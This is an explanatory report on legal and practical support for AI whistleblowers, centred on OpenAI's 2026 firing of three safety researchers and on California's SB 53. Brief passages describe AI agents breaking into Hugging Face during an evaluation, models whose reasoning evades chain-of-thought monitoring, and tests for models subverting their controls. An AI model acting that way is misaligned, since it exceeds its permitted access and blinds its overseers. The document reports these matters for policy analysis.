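# Outside support for AI whistleblowers and for researchers penalised by employers or governments

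## Who is penalised, how, and who can help from outside

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In artificial intelligence (AI), whistleblowers are usually engineers or safety researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Their reports usually concern what a model can do, or how carefully the company tests and guards it. They risk their jobs, their shares in the company and their reputation in a small industry. Researchers who report nothing run similar risks if their findings or outside contacts displease their employer, and a foreign researcher whose work displeases a government may lose the right to enter or stay in a country. Lawyers, non-profit organisations, funders, journalists, colleagues and legislators can help from outside, but they differ a good deal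 in what they can do and when.

### Three groups of people

Most whistleblower law is written for employees who report a danger or a crime. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article argues from one side. But the article is right that, whichever account is true, almost nobody outside the company can show why it acted.

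Other employees lose their jobs over their research or their contacts with outsiders, without having reported any wrongdoing. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its team for controlling future "superintelligent" systems, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what information they had leaked. OpenAI fired three more safety researchers in autumn 2026. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they blame their outspokenness or their work with outside researchers, while OpenAI blames their handling of sensitive information. Such employees have a harder case to make than a classic whistleblower, who can usually point to a report with a date and an addressee, because they may have only discussed work informally with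 an outside evaluator over several months.

In AI, these two kinds of employee are hard to tell apart, because raising concerns is part of safety staff's job. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), warns that an employer may argue that a safety researcher or tester was "merely doing their job" and so was not a whistleblower. The guide recommends that statutes expressly cover concerns raised as part of a person's duties.

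Governments have other means of penalising researchers, including immigration law. In May 2025 the United States announced a visa policy that, according to Tagliasacchi and Snyder's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (2026), directs consular officers to look for applicants whose work on social media platforms the administration regards as censorship. In December 2025 the government extended the policy to permanent residents, who could face deportation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy in July 2026, finding in *CITR v Rubio* (2026) that it probably discriminates against a viewpoint. The ruling is preliminary, and the final outcome remains open. The people affected mostly study social media rather than frontier models, but like the dismissed employees, they are penalised for their research.

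Independent testers don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They test models from outside, often unpaid, through accounts that the developer can close. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes terms of service that often forbid safety research outright, so a tester who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a legal safe harbour for this work.

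### What insiders can see

A frontier developer tests its models before release, records what goes wrong and debates internally whether the results justify delay. Outsiders see only the released product and whatever the company chooses to publish. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often the only people with both the information and the expertise to recognise a model's risks are those who helped make it.

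In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the software company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later allowed METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study AI risk, to examine internal records of the incident. Such access is valuable, but it came after the break-in and on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's staff could in principle have seen the weakness beforehand.

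Outsiders who rely on a company's public statements can be wrong for decades, as cases from older industries show. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that tobacco firms confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Scientists at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent while the company publicly called such projections speculative. These cases do not show whether AI developers behave the same way.

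Figures on who uncovers wrongdoing also suggest that most whistleblowers are insiders, though the share varies by source. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 90 per cent were insiders. Famous cases may not be typical, and none of these involved AI. They also cite a figure of 62 per cent from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets and pays for tips. That is still a majority, but it leaves a substantial share of outsiders.

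### The terms, in one example

A hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold illustrates most of the terms. A company finds in a routine safety test that a new model can, with some coaxing, plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model behind safeguards its own staff think are easy to bypass, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee who knows the results confidentially reports them to a government agency.

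That employee is a whistleblower. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law protects her from punishment for making it, which depends on what she reported, whom she told and whether she reasonably believed it. A standard example is a report to the authorities that her employer is committing fraud. If the company demotes, dismisses or sues her because of the report, that is retaliation.

Suppose instead that the company says it dismissed her for forwarding a work file to her private email, which it had always let other employees do. If the real motive was her report, the stated reason is a pretext. Disputes over dismissals in the United States depend largely on motive because most private jobs there are at-will, meaning the employer may end them at any time, for a poor reason or none, as long as the reason is not one the law forbids. A manager may dismiss a tester because he dislikes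 her manner, but not because she made a protected disclosure. Most of the evidence of motive is in the company's own files.

Vested equity is shares, or similar rights, that an employee has already earned. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk when he left in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, defines a trade secret as information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. The weights of an unreleased model are an especially clear example. They are the numbers the model acquired in training, and anyone who has them can run it.

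### How a case unfolds

A person with a concern must first decide whom to tell. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the Copilot Designer image generator was producing violent and graphic pictures. Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025, *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*). The engineer could also have gone to his manager, an outside evaluator or a newspaper. The choice matters legally because a statute that protects someone who reports to a regulator may not protect someone who tells a journalist the same thing.

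Whistleblowers usually choose more than once whether to report inside or outside their organisation. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, which run from 1978 to 2020, half of the first reports went to someone inside, but at least 83 per cent of the final ones went outside. Many whistleblowers seem to report internally first and go outside when that fails. A lawyer is most useful before the first outside report, while the employee can still choose the recipient and decide which documents, if any, to hand over. Once documents have been handed over, the lawyer's job becomes defending the employee.

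The employer may then fix the problem, dispute the facts or do nothing. It may also investigate how the employee handled company information, which can be a legitimate inquiry, a pretext or some of each. In Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers, between 57 and 67 per cent faced retaliation, and between 20 and 30 per cent unjustly lost their jobs. The lower figures count only known cases, and the upper figures add those with no record either way. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of roughly half and helped those of a smaller number. Beri and Baker warn that their sample is small and contains only people who succeeded in reporting, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate an individual AI researcher's odds. Still, punishment was common in these well-known cases, even though many of the whistleblowers were senior and well educated.

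After a penalty, a whistleblower can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may recover money or the lost job, but both routes take time. A funder can cover rent and legal fees in the meantime. Even well-paid AI employees may need this help, because much of their pay comes as shares in private companies, which they can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. Former colleagues can confirm what happened, or speak up together so that no one is exposed alone, as 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in the Right to Warn letter of June 2024. Journalists can make a penalty more damaging to the company that imposes it. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage, rather than the law, with OpenAI's retreat in Kokotajlo's case.

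Legislators usually act too late to help the person whose case prompted them, but they can change the rules for later cases. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, as Legal 500 reported in *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

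When a government imposes the penalty, there are fewer steps. The researcher has published something rather than made a confidential report, so there is no recipient to choose, and the first sign of trouble may be a refused visa. Constitutional limits on punishing speech bind the government but not private employers, which gives lawyers grounds for a challenge that they lack against a company. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the legal group Protect Democracy sued over the visa policy in March 2026, according to the institute's case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). They sued on behalf of an association of researchers, so no individual had to bring the case alone.

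### Dangerous but legal

It is far from clear that the employer in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical broke any law. An inventive prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but an employee who spoke up beforehand would be reporting a danger, and older whistleblower statutes mostly protect reports of illegality. California's general statute, which matters most because so many frontier developers have their headquarters there, covers violations of a law or regulation. Federal securities law offers only limited help. CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that AI staff can use the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform statute, where a company has broken securities laws. That may include lying to investors about a model, but it does not include a reckless release in itself.

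The gap is wide in AI because the technology has developed faster than the rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own published safety procedure, which is plainly risky but may not break any existing law. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter also complained that many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

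Some statutes do protect reports of danger. Federal employees and federal contractors may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. California's newer AI law, SB 53, covers certain reports of catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The tens of millions of dollars in Bullock and Arnold's example would fall far short of $1 billion.

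Commentators disagree about how much a lower threshold would achieve. Sayidali and colleagues favour the "substantial and specific" wording for AI, and note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is more doubtful, because experts disagree so widely about the nature and timing of AI risks that an employee may struggle to show any specific danger. It points to a proposal that would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That test suits uncertain risks much better, but companies would have to tolerate disclosures based on a forecast, which they have reasons to resist.

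### Why companies keep secrets

A model's design and weights can require an enormous investment, and a single employee may be able to take the important part. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right person, and developers would have less reason to pay for research. A leak can also injure people who have no stake in the company. An exact account of how a model helps with a cyberattack gives regulators evidence of danger, but attackers can also use it as instructions. Lawmakers also take theft seriously. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October 2026 proposal for voluntary standards against outsiders who extract a model's capabilities, a practice that one sponsor linked to China.

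These arguments justify some secrecy, but not all of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes general facts about a model's risks, which a company can usually publish safely, from details of a particular vulnerability, which should first go to those able to repair it. Much of the conflict is therefore about who receives the information. A confidential report to a competent agency exposes a company to far less than a social media post does, and Grassley's bill, as introduced, follows this distinction. It protects reports of danger made to government officials or within the company but, on Bullock and Arnold's reading, not those made to the media or watchdog groups. Third-party evaluators such as METR are hard to place under any such rule because they are neither the government nor the press, and a safety researcher may need to talk to them every week.

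## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on making AI models easier to inspect, and two of them dealt closely with outside investigators. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, while the researchers say that was a pretext. The public evidence does not settle who is right, though it shows fairly precisely where the two accounts differ.

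### Monitoring and outside review

Since late 2024, OpenAI and its competitors have released "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and people can read them for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to keep this reasoning readable. Developers could lose the ability to read it by building models that do more of their reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read. The paper's co-authors included Wang and leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

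The three describe their jobs at OpenAI in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak studied why the company's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor, and he was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. In a petition, 394 OpenAI employees endorsed the idea.

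In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the new proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt.

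When OpenAI allowed METR to examine the Hugging Face incident, METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. According to the company, Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. He messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack workspace and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

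### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused", although he too worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating the leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest, in the same period, of a person accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms.

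OpenAI's security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found on the phones that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes each message after a chosen time. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

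The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. The Free Press Journal says they also took place that day, but they may have happened slightly earlier. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the Wall Street Journal's first story said that OpenAI had "recently" informed its employees.

On 8 October the three published their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the firings had frightened former colleagues out of working in ways that OpenAI had encouraged until the week before. They asked the company to honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable and to let its safety researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also wanted OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

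OpenAI had already told staff in a memo on 7 October that it "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. It replied publicly on 9 October, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces at length. OpenAI stood by the dismissals and said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

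### Where the accounts differ

In its initial statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not publicly identified any document or fact it believes they passed on. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and were not The Information's source.

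Greenblatt also denies being The Information's source. "I take confidentiality very seriously and never share such information with reporters," he told The Wall Street Journal. His denial, even if true, doesn't establish what the three told him privately. But the leak isn't evidence against them in particular, because other OpenAI employees presumably knew how Astra worked.

The two sides also disagree about whether the researchers communicated with outsiders properly. Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak replies that talking to METR was his job and that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their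 dismissals in open letter*, the three also say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

Much of what each side says could be true. Permission to talk to someone does not include permission to use any app, and a company can reasonably want a record of conversations that touch on its secrets. Even so, dismissal is a harsh response to using the wrong app, especially from a company that said in its reply that it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Because the messages are missing, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak.

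Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason for firing her, which was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work, and says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access but it never did. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported this at once and shared the contents with nobody. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its objection harder to understand. It may have objected to how she used the access, but it has not publicly said so.

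The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI gave him his reason orally, without saying what he had told METR or when. According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, and he invited the company to send any specific concerns to the three directly. In its reply of 9 October, OpenAI did not address the lack of written reasons, saying only that it generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy hardly explains why it would withhold the reasons from the people it fired. But the lack of written reasons is weak evidence of a pretext, because an at-will employer may avoid them simply to give a future opponent in court less evidence to use.

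OpenAI has given the least detail about its most serious accusation. In its reply, it said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as finding a "pattern of misconduct". If OpenAI is right, the researchers have left something important out of their account. But they cannot easily rebut an accusation without details, and Wang says people inside the company were hearing "vague rumors" intended to discredit them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is often critical of OpenAI, pointed out that the company did not say whether it had told the three what the further breach was, but accepted that OpenAI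 could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not making it public.

The timing fits either account. OpenAI began its inquiry after a news report about a closely guarded design, and it also questioned other employees. It then fired three of its most outspoken safety advocates, who had pressed it for months on monitoring and outside access. The best evidence of its motive would probably be how it treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened an email they shouldn't have, but only OpenAI is likely to have records of that.

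### Neither a regulator nor the press

Some of what the three did was whistleblowing in the ordinary sense. Balesni took a warning about opaque model designs to a board member, and Korbak objected internally to the limits on METR's investigation. But OpenAI says it fired them for how they handled information, and its inquiry centred on contact with an outside researcher who worked for an evaluator. The three describe that contact as part of their jobs, not as a complaint to an outside authority.

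OpenAI had invited METR, and evaluators of this kind usually accept the developer's conditions. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Sharing secrets with an outsider who has signed such an agreement is much safer than sharing them with a journalist. This helps the researchers' case only up to a point, because a confidentiality agreement for one project does not entitle an evaluator to hear everything.

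Greenblatt's roles made the boundary harder to see. Over the summer he helped METR read OpenAI's logs, and he also urged the whole industry to avoid a kind of design that OpenAI had just adopted, if The Information was right. An employee could discuss the logs with him with the company's approval, then reveal a trade secret by answering a question about Astra. The employee might also have good safety reasons for wanting him to know the answer.

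Apart from whether whistleblower statutes cover such a conversation, much depends in practice on the company's own rules, and accounts of those rules also conflict. OpenAI says its policies were "clear". The three say they acted "within the working norms of the time". A written policy can be clear while managers let staff ignore it every day, and an employer that suddenly enforces such a policy can punish almost anyone. OpenAI did not quote the policies in its reply, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the researchers say they did.

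### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 led to a similar dispute. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that the company needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. In an interview summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he said the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He also says that, before firing him, OpenAI questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

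OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of a leak. He says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. As in 2026, the employee had criticised the company internally, and the company objected to something he had shared with outside researchers. But Aschenbrenner's memo to the board more clearly resembles a whistleblower's report than anything the three researchers dismissed in 2026 have described. He also says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was dismissed for, so outsiders could argue about whether sharing a brainstorming document justified it. Mowshowitz thinks this openness made OpenAI look worse in 2024 and may help explain why it said so little in 2026. That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about OpenAI's motive.

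The resemblance between the two years is only limited evidence of unfair enforcement. Safety researchers share drafts with outsiders more than most employees do, so a company that enforced its confidentiality rules fairly would probably still find some of them breaking those rules. The most detailed accounts of both years also come from the people OpenAI dismissed.

### Supporters and lawmakers

Public support came quickly. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded to the first report by saying that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company "a demand for transparency". Shaunna Thomas, who directs Guardrails Alliance, a political action committee that campaigns against concentrated control of AI, accused OpenAI of punishing insiders for their warnings. Common Dreams reported both statements. Neither Casar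 nor Thomas could have known much about the facts then, because OpenAI had said almost nothing and the three researchers had not yet published their letter.

Former OpenAI employees also spoke up. Girish Sastry said the company habitually gave vague explanations and waited for people to forget. Pamela Mishkin warned staff at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment. According to Mowshowitz, most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, while current employees kept quiet. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His report is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but current employees who share that fear are unlikely to confirm it in public. METR, which depends on OpenAI for access, declined to comment on the firings.

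Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions about its rogue agents on 9 September, before the dismissals. One question was what role the Safety and Security Committee had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with independent auditors. A month later, the three researchers addressed their letter to that committee. As far as is publicly known, by early December they had not filed a legal claim, no official body had opened an inquiry into their dismissals, and OpenAI had not answered a demand from Casar.

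### New agreements with evaluators

Recent contracts partly meet the researchers' request for clear rules on outside contact. On 12 September, before the firings, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in October. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR's staff get "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal tools. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's employees should share information with them except in categories with a high risk of leaking, such as model architectures.

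This rule makes sharing the default, so an employee only has to know the exceptions. But one exception covers architectures, which OpenAI suspected its researchers of discussing. Even under Anthropic's rule, an employee who told METR about an unreleased design could be disciplined, however serious the safety concern.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Balesni had feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but it has not done so. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, though OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

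Apollo Research's terms deal most directly with staff contact. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

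An approved list might have helped Korbak, who could have pointed to it when investigators questioned his contact with METR. It does little to help an employee who wants to report a manager's conduct in confidence, because OpenAI would learn of the approach before the evaluator heard the report. Apollo's team may well find dangerous behaviour in models, but under these terms staff who are not on the list cannot report to it in confidence.

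Transluce's team will have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve the team's members, decides whether to grant further access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which requests the company refused. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disagreements directly to the committee without going through OpenAI's managers. The agreement does not give OpenAI's employees the same option.

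Critics say that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors see; the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The critics are right about access, since Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to.

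It is hard to tell whether the dismissals affected these terms. Before the firings, Glaese already wanted to shield intellectual property from evaluators, and OpenAI had already promised outside access. The company does not appear to have published general rules for employees who talk to safety researchers outside the four agreements, as Balesni did when he shared his proposal with Greenblatt. Wang has said she worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Under Apollo's terms, employees who are not on the approved list have a practical reason for that fear, whatever OpenAI's reason for firing Wang.

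## What United States law protects today

No single federal statute protects all whistleblowers in private companies. An AI researcher is usually protected only if a state or federal rule covers her job, what she reported and whom she told. California has rules specifically for AI safety staff in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, but Congress has not passed it.

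### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

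The whistleblower chapter protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Safety researchers clearly qualify, and security engineers who guard the weights probably do. A software engineer who comes across alarming test results while fixing something else probably doesn't. The definition excludes contractors and unpaid testers.

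A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. Danger from publicly available information or from lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

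These conditions exclude some serious dangers. For example, if a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital network, the criminal may have supervised the model too closely for the attack to qualify.

A covered employee may also report that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, without having to estimate how many deaths could result. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. A large developer that releases a model without following its framework now breaks California law, and safety staff can report the violation.

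The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but SB 53 protects only reports to certain recipients: the state's Attorney General, any federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, third-party evaluators and California's Office of Emergency Services, although the same statute requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. An employee who contacts the office instead of the Attorney General would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

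Large developers must also run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must give the employee who reported monthly updates on the investigation and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or in writing once a year.

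Employees can reach the Attorney General through an existing state hotline. The office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The public can't obtain covered employees' reports through a records request. The Attorney General may, however, share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports, without names. The first summary may give outsiders some idea of how often staff use the law, though SB 53 doesn't require a count of lawsuits.

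If the company retaliates, the employee can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. This order may be the most useful remedy in the statute, because if a researcher gets her job back only after three years of litigation, the model she worried about will be obsolete.

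### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected many more people. Any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could have qualified under them, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted dozens of changes between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Wiener's communications director said the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Wiener could not recall many of the details.

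Some of the bill's early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, said the narrower scope threatened accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. This is a slight exaggeration, because the law requires a reasonable belief rather than proof. But an employee still has to judge whether more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, and a lawyer can't promise that a court will find that judgment reasonable.

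Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would tempt some to use the law unfairly against their employers, and that companies had a real interest in guarding trade secrets and avoiding public fights. Gandhi has a point about abuse, since an employee who expects to lose her job has a reason to file a safety complaint first. The trade-secret argument is weaker, because a contractor who reports confidentially to the Attorney General exposes no more than an employee who does. Contractors may also see just as much of the danger.

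SB 53 protects warnings made before harm occurs as well as after it, as Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press in November 2025. The newspaper goes too far in concluding that the law protects most reports only after someone has suffered harm. The late amendments limited several kinds of "critical safety incident" to events that had already caused injury, but that definition governs which events companies must report and which employees are covered. Protection for a covered employee's report depends on catastrophic risk, which need only be foreseeable and material.

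He had less reason to call protection for people who report lawful but dangerous practices "a very bold new step". Bullock and Arnold point out that federal law already protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions, and the newspaper found that workers in the aviation and car industries also have broader protection than SB 53 provides. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits SB 53 with giving AI staff a secure channel, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

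### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry and job who report a suspected breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a breach, but she is still protected if it turns out that none happened.

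This older statute protects safety researchers better than SB 53 does in several ways. It applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so an employer can't dismiss a safety researcher's warning as routine work. It also covers an employee whom the company punishes because it thinks she may report something later. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a bartender's unpaid wages, that a report counts even if the recipient already knows the facts. This ruling helps AI safety staff, who often repeat warnings that their managers have already heard.

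The older statute's one serious weakness for AI staff is that it doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone who violated the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no such exception, so a safety researcher who gives the Attorney General a detailed account of a model's design may need to rely on SB 53.

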